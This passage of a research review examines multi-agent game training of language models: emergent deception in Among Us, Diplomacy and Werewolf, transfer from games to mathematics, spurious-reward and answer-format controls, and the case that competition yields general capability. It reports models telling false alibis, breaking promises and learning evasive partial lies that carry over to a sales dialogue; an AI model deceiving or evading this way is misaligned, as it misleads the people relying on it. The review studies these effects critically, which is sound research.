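Lying is hard to call emergent in models trained on human text, because that text contains many lies. Such a model may give a false alibi because it has read similar ones, because the prompt made lying useful, or because training on the game made lying more frequent.

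Llama 3.2 did not learn from the Among Us games, so its behaviour in them can't have emerged from playing. That behaviour shows what a pretrained model does when a prompt gives it a reason to deceive. The Minion did learn from playing, but the researchers rewarded it for votes against innocent players, which is close to rewarding misdirection directly. Training may have produced the particular accusations, but the researchers chose misdirection as the goal.

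Cicero's self-play took place without conversation, because simulating messages would have taken too much computation. That training therefore could not reward it for false promises. It broke promises because it combined a dialogue model that learned from people with a planner that could later choose different moves. Nobody programmed this behaviour, and the designers tried to prevent it, but it isn't functional deception in the strict sense, which requires training to reinforce behaviour because it misleads. Cicero predicted how each player would respond to a message, and its designers added the filter that withheld damaging messages. It is therefore a poor example of learning to hide information without an explicit model of the opponent, which is how *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites it.

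Lewis and colleagues' negotiator comes closest to emergent deception, because it was rewarded only for points and its human examples were mostly honest. But the study did not compare how often the negotiator feigned interest in items before and after reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether that training made the behavior more common.

A written record of a model's beliefs doesn't necessarily show whether it is lying. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a separate program track the players' probable roles in 1,080 games of Werewolf. The good side won more often when players could see these beliefs, but the players' actions directly matched them only about 21% of the time. An action that contradicts a recorded belief may be strategic, mistaken, or based on something the record left out.

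Claims about past events are easier to check. If an impostor is told in its prompt that it was in Electrical but tells the others it was in Medbay, it contradicts information it had when it spoke. Researchers could count these false alibis before and after training on wins and losses, in two versions of the game. In one, the other players would have to rely on what the impostor said. In the other, they would see a log of everyone's movements, so a false alibi couldn't work. If false alibis became more common only in the first version, this would be good evidence that training had reinforced lies because they misled the other players. If they increased equally in both, the model might only have learned to talk like an impostor.

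## Whether skills learned in games carry over to other tasks

Agents usually get better at the game they train on. Transfer means that training on one task improves performance on another. Researchers use the word for results as different as beating an unfamiliar opponent and solving more mathematics problems.

### Four kinds of test

The tests differ in what is new to the agent.

| What is new | Example |
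|---|---|
| The opponent | A Werewolf agent plays against a language model it never met in training |
| The variant | A tic-tac-toe agent plays on a five-by-five board |
| The game | An agent that trained on Werewolf plays Spyfall |
| The kind of task | An agent that trained on poker solves a mathematics problem |

An agent can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. The superhuman Go program KataGo lost to an unfamiliar opponent, and the hide-and-seek agents' practice at building forts didn't help them shelter a cylinder.

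A higher score on another task doesn't prove that skills from a game carried over. A language model's score can rise because it has learned to write its answers where the scoring program looks for them, or because almost any further training would have helped. To attribute the gain to the game, researchers have to compare training on the game with other training.

DeepMind's XLand project (2021) tried to teach agents transferable skills by training them on about 700,000 games. A program generated the games by combining three-dimensional worlds with simple goals, such as holding a certain object or staying out of an opponent's sight. The agents earned at least some reward on every held-out task that a human could solve, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. Earning some reward is a low bar, however, and the agents often seemed to move things around until something worked.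 A successor called AdA (2023) improved at new tasks over a few attempts, about as quickly as people did, without any change to its weights. Both projects tested agents in the same kind of simulated world they had trained in, so the results provide little evidence about tasks outside it.

### New games with hidden roles

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, tested new opponents, new games and a task that isn't a game. They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights, on three games:

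- Werewolves, their version of Werewolf.
- Undercover, in which most players share a secret word and two players have a related one.
- Insider, in which players look for a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions and then try to identify the player who knew it all along.

They held out Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon, which also have hidden roles but different rules. In Resistance, for example, spies secretly sabotage missions.

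The model first learned to imitate the winners' turns in 292 games won by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B. It was then trained by reinforcement learning while playing a single seat, with frozen copies of the imitation-trained model as its teammates and Gemma-3-27B playing the other team. The reward depended on whether it won or lost, with a penalty for malformed moves.

He and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method that takes its baseline from repeated attempts at the same starting position. The model played each deal eight times. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the model won two of the eight games, the baseline is −0.5. Each win is then 1.5 above the baseline and each loss 0.5 below it. (GRPO also rescales these differences.)

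The table shows win rates against Gemma-3-27B when the trained model controlled a whole team.

| Stage | Training games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Strategy notes from GPT-5, no training | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| Imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |

Imitation helped a lot on the training games but hardly at all on the others, while reinforcement learning helped on both. Zhang and colleagues had found rewards for wins and losses unreliable in games of this kind. They may have worked better here because the imitation stage had already produced a model that won often enough to learn from its results.

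The 54.4% is probably too optimistic, however. He and colleagues reported the main run after 180 training steps because it did best on the held-out games then. After 240 steps, its win rate had risen to 85.6% on the training games but fallen to 44.7% on the held-out ones. In a repeat run, the model reached 81.4% on the training games, but its win rate on the held-out games peaked at 51.4% after 60 steps and fell to 38.1% after 180, slightly below the imitator's.

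Ten further runs, with half as many games per update, give a better estimate of transfer to new games. After the same 240 steps, they averaged 45.8% on the held-out games, ranging from 40.6% to 50.8%. Skills therefore did transfer in this experiment, but the gain was closer to 6 percentage points than to 15.

The decline after 180 steps came mostly from the hidden roles in held-out games. Spies in Resistance win by sabotaging missions, but the share they sabotaged fell from 98% at step 180 to 60% at step 240. In Chameleon, a player who is caught can still win by naming the secret word. The model's success at this dropped from 92% to 37%, and in one game it guessed its own clue.

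Transfer beyond hidden-role games was weaker still. He and colleagues entered the models in a tournament of 17 competitive games. The four-billion-parameter model's rating rose by 42 Elo points, but the gain came from the hidden-role games. Its performance in bluffing games and simple payoff-table games did not change significantly.

### What transferred to a new opponent

The main model also played against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not played in training. The main model won 57.2% of the training games, compared with 46.4% for the imitator, and 37.5% of the held-out games, compared with the imitator's 31.9%.

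These averages hide a large difference between the two sides. The majority side has to find the hidden players, who try to avoid discovery.

| Side and opponent | Imitation | After 180 steps of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, against Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority, against Qwen3.8-27B | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden, against Gemma-3-27B | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden, against Qwen3.8-27B | 37.5% | 37.5% |

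The majority side improved by about the same amount against both opponents. The hidden side improved only against Gemma, the opponent it had trained with, which suggests it had learned to fool Gemma rather than to hide in general.

The majority side had mainly learned to vote together, which it did partly by copying each other's messages. In one recorded game of Werewolves, a villager reported that two players were pushing to target Shirley. The other villagers, including Shirley, repeated this almost word for word, and all four voted out a werewolf. This works well when all the teammates are copies of one model. He and colleagues didn't test the model with human teammates, who might not follow such a convention.

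### Self-play compared with a fixed opponent

He and colleagues also tried self-play, with one model controlling both teams. After 40 steps, it won 68.6% of the training games against Gemma, a model it had never faced, compared with 68.1% for single-seat training. But the self-play model collapsed near step 90, which none of the 12 single-seat runs did. It wrote until it hit the length limit, and restarting the training didn't help.

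Self-play had reached 42.8% on the held-out games before the collapse. He and colleagues compare this with the 54.4% from single-seat training and conclude that a fixed, stronger opponent works best. Their evidence is good on stability but less convincing on transfer, because 54.4% is the best result of the main run, and the repeat of that run ended at 38.1%, below the self-play model.

In a third arrangement, the learning model controlled every seat on one team against Gemma. It reached 80.3% on the training games, matching single-seat training, but levelled off at about 47% on the held-out games. Single-seat training may have transferred better because the model's frozen teammates could not adapt to its changes in play.

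### Lying outside the game

To test whether deception learned in games affects other conversations, He and colleagues used AI-LieDar, in which a language model talks to someone while it has a reason to hide a problem, such as a product's faulty zipper. GPT-6-Luna played the human and judged the 290 dialogues. A partial lie means that the model conceals the problem or is evasive about it.

| Stage | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
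|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| Imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, 180 steps | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, 240 steps | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

The share of truthful dialogues didn't change significantly after the imitation stage, but partial lies replaced outright falsehoods. Counting only outright falsehoods would therefore make the model seem more honest after reinforcement learning.

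The model's play changed in a similar way. When it played on the hidden side, the share of its messages that stated a known falsehood fell from 13% after imitation to 7% after 240 steps, while the share that accused a player it knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%. Other players can often check a false claim about an event but can rarely disprove a suspicion. A model that learns to avoid checkable claims in the game might well become evasive outside it too, for example about a zipper.

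This result suggests that a style of deception transferred from games to ordinary dialogue. But He and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on games without deception, so longer training of any kind might have made the model vaguer. That comparison would be worth making, because evasion is harder to detect than a false statement.

### From small games to mathematics

SPIRAL, which used self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game, is the best-known case of transfer from games to other tasks. Liu and colleagues tested its models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two with multiple-choice questions, mostly about science and other academic subjects. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model trained to continue text but not yet trained to act as an assistant.

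| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Imitating expert games of Kuhn poker | 37.4 |
| Imitating expert games of all three | 39.7 |
| Self-play in Kuhn poker | 43.4 |
| Self-play in all three | 44.5 |

Imitating expert games raised scores by 5.7 points and self-play raised them by 10.5, so imitation produced more than half of the self-play gain without any competition during training. The expert games came from Qwen3-32B, a larger model, and included its reasoning.

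Kuhn poker alone produced nine-tenths of the gain, though the game is so simple that the model can't have learned much mathematics from it. Liu and colleagues found examples of three habits in the model's reasoning in both games and mathematics: going through cases one at a time, calculating expected values, and recognising patterns. A player who holds a queen and faces a bet does best to consider separately the cases where the opponent holds the jack and the king, and the same method helps with many competition problems. On this account, the game gave the model practice in using methods it already had.

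The size of the gain depended on the starting model. Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 39.5 to 49.6, and Octothinker-8B-Base gained 8.0 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points. Self-play may therefore have taught the base models some habits that instruction training also teaches, such as working through a problem and finishing with a clear answer.

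The transfer also depended on SPIRAL's separate baselines for the two roles, without which the models stopped reasoning. A single baseline for both roles would be close to 0, since one player's win is the other's loss. If the first player averages 0.4, training would on average push up everything the first player writes by 0.4 and push down everything the second player writes by the same amount, whether the reasoning was good or bad. These pushes cancel out over a very large number of games, but each update uses only a small sample. The resulting noise can hide the small benefit of careful reasoning, and then the reward does nothing to keep the models reasoning.

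Liu and colleagues also report that training against fixed opponents failed where self-play succeeded, the opposite of what He and colleagues found. The models' different starting points may explain this. A model that loses nearly every game to a strong opponent learns little from the reward, whereas He and colleagues' model was already winning 57% of its training games after imitation learning.

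### MARSHAL and Stratagem

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu et al., 2026) extended self-play to cooperative games as well as competitive ones. Its agents, trained from Qwen3-4B, improved by up to 28.7% on held-out games. The researchers then placed an agent in systems where several models work on a problem together, and scores on reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.5% on average and by up to 10.0% on AIME, a mathematics competition. Since the training included cooperation, the overall gain can't be credited to competition alone.

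Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, used SPIRAL's three games but changed what training reinforces. They argue that a win can reinforce a rule of thumb that is useless elsewhere, such as "King beats Queen", as easily as a general method. GPT-4 therefore scores the reasoning in a sample of games, and the advantage for a game becomes

$$A = A_{\text{game}} \cdot \varphi + 0.2\,\psi$$

A_game is the result minus the role's baseline. The score φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is. The score ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether that reasoning develops over the game. For example, a player who finishes 0.8 above the baseline with φ = 0.5 and ψ = 1 gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6.

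The trained model solved 20% of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B-Base, and 60% of the 40 problems on AMC 2023, compared with 50%. These gains amount to three and four problems. They also depend partly on the judgement of a much stronger model, which supplied some of the reward alongside the game.

Feng and colleagues reran SPIRAL using Liu and colleagues' code. They got 45% on AMC 2023, two problems fewer than the untrained model, and about 71% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Liu and colleagues had reported 61.6% and 78.2% on the same tests. The rerun suggests that the size of SPIRAL's gain depends on details of the set-up, though a single rerun doesn't refute the original result.

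### Taking GameSmith apart

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to supply many more games. They had a language model write new two-player games within three templates based on SPIRAL's games. The code for rewards and hidden information was fixed, so the model could not introduce errors there. A second model wrote its own version of each game from the same description, and the researchers rejected the game if the two versions ever gave different results. This left 26 new games, which they expanded by varying the rules, board size and notation. Including the original three games, they had 336 variants.

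Training began with distillation, in which Qwen3-32B played the games against itself and Qwen3-4B-Base learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. The smaller model then trained by self-play. Li and colleagues measured the average score on 13 benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning, so the figures aren't comparable with SPIRAL's.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average score |
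|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitating the teacher's moves without its reasoning | 28.8 |
| Imitating the teacher on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Imitating the teacher on problems that aren't games | 60.8 |
| Imitating the teacher on the GameSmith games | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

The whole procedure added 19.4 points. Imitating the same teacher on ordinary reasoning problems would have added 15.3 points, or 79% of the gain. Using games instead of those problems added 1.7 points, and self-play added 2.4. The small model competed only in this last stage, so competition can account for at most about 12% of the total gain.

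Even the 2.4 points may not all be due to competition, because self-play was also the first time the model learned from its own results instead of by copying. Separating the two effects would require giving the distilled model the same amount of reinforcement learning on problems without an opponent.

The gain also depends on the learning algorithm. With hundreds of variants, most of SPIRAL's running averages would rest on very few games. Li and colleagues' method, CRAB, combines two estimates into a baseline:

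$$b = \frac{K\bar y + \kappa m}{K + \kappa}$$

Here ȳ is the average return from K other plays of the same game from the same seat, and m is a prediction from results across all the games. κ controls how much the prediction counts, and Li and colleagues set it to 4. When the model plays a game five times, K is 4 and the two estimates count equally. If the other four plays averaged 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. CRAB also subtracts an estimate of how favourable the current position is. When they used SPIRAL's baselines on the same games and starting model, self-play added 0.2 points instead of 2.4.

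Among the other models, self-play with CRAB added 2.8 points for Qwen3-8B-Base, 0.9 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.3 for GLM-4-9B. For Mistral-Nemo, imitating the teacher on problems that aren't games gave a score of 53.7, compared with 47.9 from games.

The better evidence that games help is in mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.7 on the mathematics benchmarks after imitating the teacher's games, compared with 40.6 after imitating its work on other problems, even though 43% of those problems were competition mathematics. With the amount of data held constant, increasing the number of game families from four to 23 also raised the overall average from 59.1 to 63.5. Both results come from learning by imitation, so they don't show that a learner benefits from having an opponent.

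### Rewards that carry no information

Comparisons with other data also can't rule out that reinforcement learning improves a model whatever it rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that this can happen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and measured its accuracy on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. In the paper's first version, rewarding the model just for putting its answer in the required format raised accuracy by 13.8 points.

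The paper traces the effect of random rewards to a detail of GRPO, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability from its old value. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 stops being pushed down at 0.72, but its upper limit of 1.08 can never be reached, because no probability exceeds 1. A token with a probability of 0.01 is limited in both directions, at 0.008 and 0.012. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so tokens that are already common tend to become more common. This model had a useful habit of writing out its reasoning as computer code, and the share of answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards.

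*Checking the Checkers* (2026) offers a different explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. This suggests that the Qwen model had seen many of the problems before, and random rewards may have helped it recall the answers. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

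Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated problems. They trained versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in pretraining. Random rewards did little for early versions but sometimes helped later ones a great deal. In one test they replaced the questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs still raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run exceeded 23%.

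*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment with three models. The Qwen base model improved clearly, its instruction-trained version improved only slightly, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse. SPIRAL's results are similar, with gains of about 10 points for Qwen base models and 2 for the same Llama model. The resemblance is close enough that a random-reward control on SPIRAL's games and models would be very useful, but it doesn't show that SPIRAL's gains are spurious. The two papers used different Qwen models, and SPIRAL raised the score on AIME 2025 from 6.2 to 13.3, where random rewards had mostly failed to help, although that is a difference of about two problems.

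### Better answers or a better format

A format-only reward tests whether a model has only learned to put its answers in the expected format. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this formatting effect in published models without training new ones. Scoring programs often look for the final answer inside a "boxed" command. On one science question, Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct final answer in an ordinary sentence, and a program that read only boxes marked it wrong. The version trained on mathematics gave the same answer in a box and was marked correct.

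On 500 such questions, the measured gain from reinforcement learning was 30.6 points when the box-reading program scored the answers. When Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that could find an answer in either place, the gain was 9.8 points. Across four pairs of models with about seven billion weights, 82% of the apparent gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics came from changes in answer format.

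The formatting problem doesn't affect every result. In free-form mathematics, the original models already boxed nearly all their answers, and one larger pair of models showed almost no gain from formatting. SPIRAL's and GameSmith's mathematics scores are therefore probably less affected than their multiple-choice scores. Lyu's method needs only the stored outputs, so researchers could apply it to both projects without repeating any training.

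### Controls on logic problems, and games without an opponent

In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran both reward controls on logic problems instead of games. Their program generates facts and rules about invented properties, and the model has to pick the one conclusion that follows. They trained Qwen3-4B, which already follows instructions, unlike the base model. They tested it on benchmarks with the same names as SPIRAL's eight.

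| Training | New logic problems | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 49.4 |
| Random reward | 32.2 | 48.1 |
| Reward for format only | 37.4 | 49.4 |
| Reward for correct answers | 90.3 | 55.7 |
| Imitating correct proofs | 97.3 | 24.1 |

Neither control helped, so the 6.3-point gain in this experiment depended on rewarding correct answers. The model that imitated proofs learned the logic problems best, but its score on other tasks fell by half. In SPIRAL and GameSmith, imitation improved the benchmark scores, probably because the models copied a larger language model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues' proofs came from a search program, and imitating them seems to have displaced the model's usual ways of working.

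Training on harder logic problems raised the average to 60.1, a gain of 10.7 points. SPIRAL's gain was about the same, but it trained against an opponent and started from a weaker model.

Games without an opponent can also help. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 tasks from puzzles, arcade games and similar environments, presented as grids of text symbols. They gave other copies of the model the same kind of training on 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems. They then tested all the copies on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems.

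| Training | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Programming | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

The model trained on games has only a small lead over the one trained on mathematics, which had just 100 problems to learn from. Reasoning Gym also includes games, which may favour the model trained on them. Results on harder mathematics and on real software repairs were inconclusive. Still, the improvement over the untrained model shows that a model can learn something useful from a game without playing against anyone.

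### Which studies ran which controls

| Study | Comparisons it reports |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (SPIRAL) | Imitation of expert games, fixed opponents |
| Li and colleagues (GameSmith) | Imitation on problems that aren't games, imitation without reasoning |
| He and colleagues | Strategy notes, imitation, fixed opponents against self-play |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues (GlyphBench) | Reinforcement learning on mathematics and on programming |
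| Wang and colleagues (logic problems) | Random reward, format-only reward, imitation of proofs |

Li and colleagues label GameSmith's imitation without reasoning "Format", but it does not use a format-only reward. Copying boxed moves alone makes a model worse, but this result does not show what would happen if self-play rewarded the model for a properly boxed move whether or not it won.

He and colleagues did not run either reward control or train a model on non-game data. Their result on held-out games is less vulnerable to the format problem, since a model can't win Resistance by putting its answer in a box. But some of the gain could come from making fewer malformed moves or from communicating in a way that happens to work well with Gemma.

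Wang and colleagues' controls can't fill these gaps, because Mao and colleagues found that the effect of a random reward depends on the starting model. For SPIRAL, the most direct control would keep the games, the model and the number of updates the same but choose the reported winner by a coin toss. The model would still read the rules, reason and choose legal moves, but playing well would no longer make a reward more likely. If the mathematics scores rose nearly as much, competition could not be the reason for the gain.

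## The argument that competition leads to general capability

Transfer experiments show what a limited amount of play adds to a particular model. Some researchers hope for much more. They think that agents that keep learning from one another could become capable in general, meaning that they could achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations. The argument for competition as a route to this has four premises:

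1. Competition keeps producing new tasks.
2. Agents need general skills to succeed at those tasks.
3. Agents acquire these skills and keep them.
4. The cost is bearable compared with other routes.

The argument combines the work of several groups. Its first premise comes from Leibo and colleagues' account of autocurricula. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that maximising almost any reward in a rich environment takes a wide range of abilities, and conjectures that a powerful learner would acquire them. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) argues that algorithms that generate their own learning problems may be the fastest route to general AI. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argues that a superhuman AI must be able to keep making discoveries. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025)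 argues that AI will have to learn mostly from its own experience because useful human data are running out.

None of these works defends the whole argument. Most are about learning from experience in general, and Clune rejects the first premise for games with fixed rules.

### Whether the new tasks run out

Leibo and colleagues take their model from evolution, where one species' innovation changes the environment for others. Early photosynthesising organisms, for example, released the oxygen that many later species depended on. Cooperation can create new problems too. Villagers who overgraze their shared pasture may agree to punish anyone who keeps doing it, but then each would rather leave the punishing to somebody else.

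Hughes and colleagues offer a way to say exactly when a process keeps producing something new. An observer watches a series of products, such as successive versions of a Go program, and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products. The process is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

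$$\text{for all } t < T \text{ there is a } T' > T \text{ with } \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{for all } t < t' < T, \quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Novelty, the first condition, means that something harder to predict always comes later. Learnability, the second, means that seeing more of the series makes the rest easier to predict. A television showing static isn't open-ended, because once the observer has learned the statistics of static, nothing new appears. Agents that cycle from rock to paper to scissors also fail the novelty condition.

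Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers, since it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. But they call it narrow, because self-play in Go can't produce discoveries that combine ideas from different fields. Clune says no amount of self-play in Go, Dota or virtual soccer will produce an agent that can drive, write poetry or do science. Because the opponents change while the rest of the environment stays as its designers made it, competition may go on producing new tasks that are all of the same kind.

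One reply is to let the environment change as well. Clune and colleagues did this with an algorithm called POET. It starts with one simulated robot on an easy obstacle course. Once the robot does well enough, POET makes a slightly altered copy of the course, perhaps with a wider gap. It discards new courses that are too easy or too hard for the current robots, and starts training a copy of the best robot on each one it keeps. It also moves robots between courses, which helps when the robot on one course has stopped improving and a robot trained on another course can do better there.

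POET can only vary terrain features such as the roughness of the ground and the size of gaps and obstacles, so Hughes and colleagues expect it to stop producing anything new once its robots can cross every possible terrain. AdA, the successor to DeepMind's XLand agents, had 25 billion task variants, but its novelty still began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to limits in both the tasks and the size of the network.

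Clune's longer-term proposal is a neural network that could generate any possible learning environment, and Hughes and colleagues suggest using the internet as the environment. Either might remove the limit, but competition would then contribute less, because most of the variety would come from the environment instead of from opponents.

### Whether winning takes general skill

Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects. To earn as many points as possible, it might have to recognise pebbles, understand how tides move them, persuade people to help, and eventually set up a pebble-collecting company. A simple reward can therefore require many abilities if the world is complicated enough. If that world includes other learning agents, the agent may also need to bluff, hide information or randomise its moves to avoid exploitation.

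TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that this claim is almost too vague to mean anything, and that its defenders show only that known solutions are consistent with it. The pebble example shows that general skills would help an agent that already had them, but not that a learner would be rewarded for each step towards acquiring them. If the agent collects 200 pebbles a day by walking along the nearest beach, its first clumsy attempts at persuading people would probably yield fewer, so training would make those attempts rarer.

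Clune calls a reward deceptive if it leads a learner away from the best solution. For example, rewarding engineers for devices that heat food a little faster would not have led them to the microwave oven, which came out of research on radar.

Competition can sometimes stop a learner from relying on a narrow trick. If rivals strip the nearest beach every morning, for example, the learner gains little by walking along it. But the easiest alternative may be another narrow trick, such as getting up earlier. The adversary that beat KataGo won with a trick that amateurs could defeat, and the agents in hide-and-seek learned little general building skill from hundreds of millions of games.

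A defender could reply that a trick works only until opponents learn to counter it, so longer competition against more varied opponents would leave only general skills. That may be true, but it is a prediction about richer environments than those tested so far. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are far narrower than the environments animals face, and they offer no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need.

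### Whether agents keep what they learn

According to Silver and colleagues, an agent that can keep improving its reward must eventually develop any ability its environment repeatedly requires. In an arms race, however, a skill can stop being necessary when the opponents change, and agents trained by self-play tend to forget what they have learned.

Some forgetting is harmless. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences played by human experts, and later dropped some of them for better variants. But a reward for winning does nothing to preserve any skill that doesn't help against the current opponents, even one that would be useful outside the game.

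A league like AlphaStar's preserves only the skills needed to beat its stored opponents. POET keeps a separate robot for each obstacle course, so the population retains many skills, though no single robot has them all. Clune's group has also worked on forgetting directly, with a network that learned to limit its own forgetting over a sequence of 600 tasks.

Leibo and colleagues think humans solved the problem through culture. People copy useful innovations, and a large population is less likely to lose a technique when one expert dies. Other animals also compete, but their innovations don't build on one another in the same way because they lack such a long cultural memory. On this account, competition isn't enough by itself, and Leibo and colleagues answer "Perhaps not" when they ask whether autocurricula will generate enough diversity.

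### The analogy with human evolution

Clune's best argument that a simple process can produce general intelligence is that evolution has already done it. Whether competition between minds was the main cause is a separate question. Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, gave the classic argument that social life was the main cause.

Humphrey was puzzled that apes do so well on laboratory tests of reasoning when their lives in the wild seem to require so little of it. The gorillas he watched had plentiful food and few predators, and did little except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees use tools to catch termites, but they learn how by trial and error or by copying others. Humphrey concluded that the hard problems apes face are social. A primate benefits from keeping its group together and from outmanoeuvring other members, who respond to whatever it does.

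This sets up what Humphrey called a ratchet. If clever animals do better socially and have more offspring, the next generation is cleverer on average, and each animal needs still more intelligence to outwit its rivals. The process resembles self-play. Humphrey expected the ratchet to stop when social manoeuvring left too little time for finding food.

Humphrey compared social life to chess, but added that a chess player only wants to win, while social animals partly adopt one another's goals. He called this sympathy and thought it limited selfishness, so social life as he described it is not a zero-sum game.

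Humphrey also expected social intelligence to work badly on some other problems, as when people bargain with the weather through prayer or gamblers keep betting on red as if the roulette wheel would eventually give in. He thought that treating things like people had sometimes helped, for instance in farming, where the grower and the plants respond to each other. But the argument for competition needs a much more direct route from social skill to general ability.

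In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) tested 96 animals from six primate species on one social and one non-social task. Species that live in larger groups did better on the social task but not on the non-social one. Two tasks provide only limited evidence, but the result is what one would expect if social competition mainly produced social skills.

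Studies differ on how much social life contributed to the evolution of brain size. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* describes a mathematical model in which individuals use their skills to get energy from four types of challenge. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* gives the mixture of these challenges that best reproduces the brain and body sizes of modern humans.

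| Type of challenge | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Foraging alone | 60% |
| Cooperative | Foraging with a partner | 30% |
| Competition between groups | Two people outsmarting two others | 10% |
| Competition between individuals | Outsmarting one other person | 0% |

The last row describes the kind of challenge that drives Humphrey's ratchet. The shares are only moderate evidence against Humphrey because they are the values that make the model fit, not measurements of how early humans spent their time.

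The social explanation has support too. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 analyses of primate brains. Sociality and cooperation correlated with absolute brain size, while diet correlated with brain size relative to the body, so which explanation the evidence favours depends partly on how brain size is measured. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) supports both explanations. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* argues against the social explanation for octopuses, squid and their relatives.

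Even if Humphrey was right about primates, they also had to find food, move about and cope with the weather, so their rivalry took place in a world that already demanded many other skills. An agent that only plays Go faces no such demands. Evolution also took what Clune calls "unfathomable amounts of computation", so its success shows that this route to general capability exists, but not that anyone has enough computing power to follow it.

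### Pretraining got there first

One objection to the premise about cost is that language models became broadly capable by learning to predict human text, before any agent trained by self-play came close. Silver and Sutton accept this history. They write that agents trained in simulators never progressed from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended real-world problems, while models trained on human data acquired a wide range of skills.

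They reply that imitation limits how capable a model can become. They argued in 2025 that most of the data that could improve a strong model had already gone into training or soon would, and that new theorems and technologies aren't in the data. Silver and colleagues had earlier made a similar argument, that a huge collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

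Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by humans and then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that a program can learn a great deal from its own attempts. But AlphaProof practised with a system that checks proofs and had no opponent, so its success isn't evidence that competition leads to general capability. The rewards that Silver and Sutton propose for future agents, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, don't involve opponents either.

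Hughes and colleagues suggest combining pretraining, which gives a model broad knowledge and some sense of what people find interesting, with an open-ended process that lets it discover things that weren't in its training data. This is easier to defend than the original argument, because competition only has to add something to a model that already has a good deal of general capability, rather than produce that capability from random weights. SPIRAL and GameSmith tested this weaker claim, and in GameSmith, self-play added much less than imitation did.

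### Models that set their own problems

A pretrained model can also generate its own tasks without playing a game. In Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, one language model proposes problems and solves them. *SPADE* traces the idea to work by Sukhbaatar and colleagues in which one agent set challenges for another.

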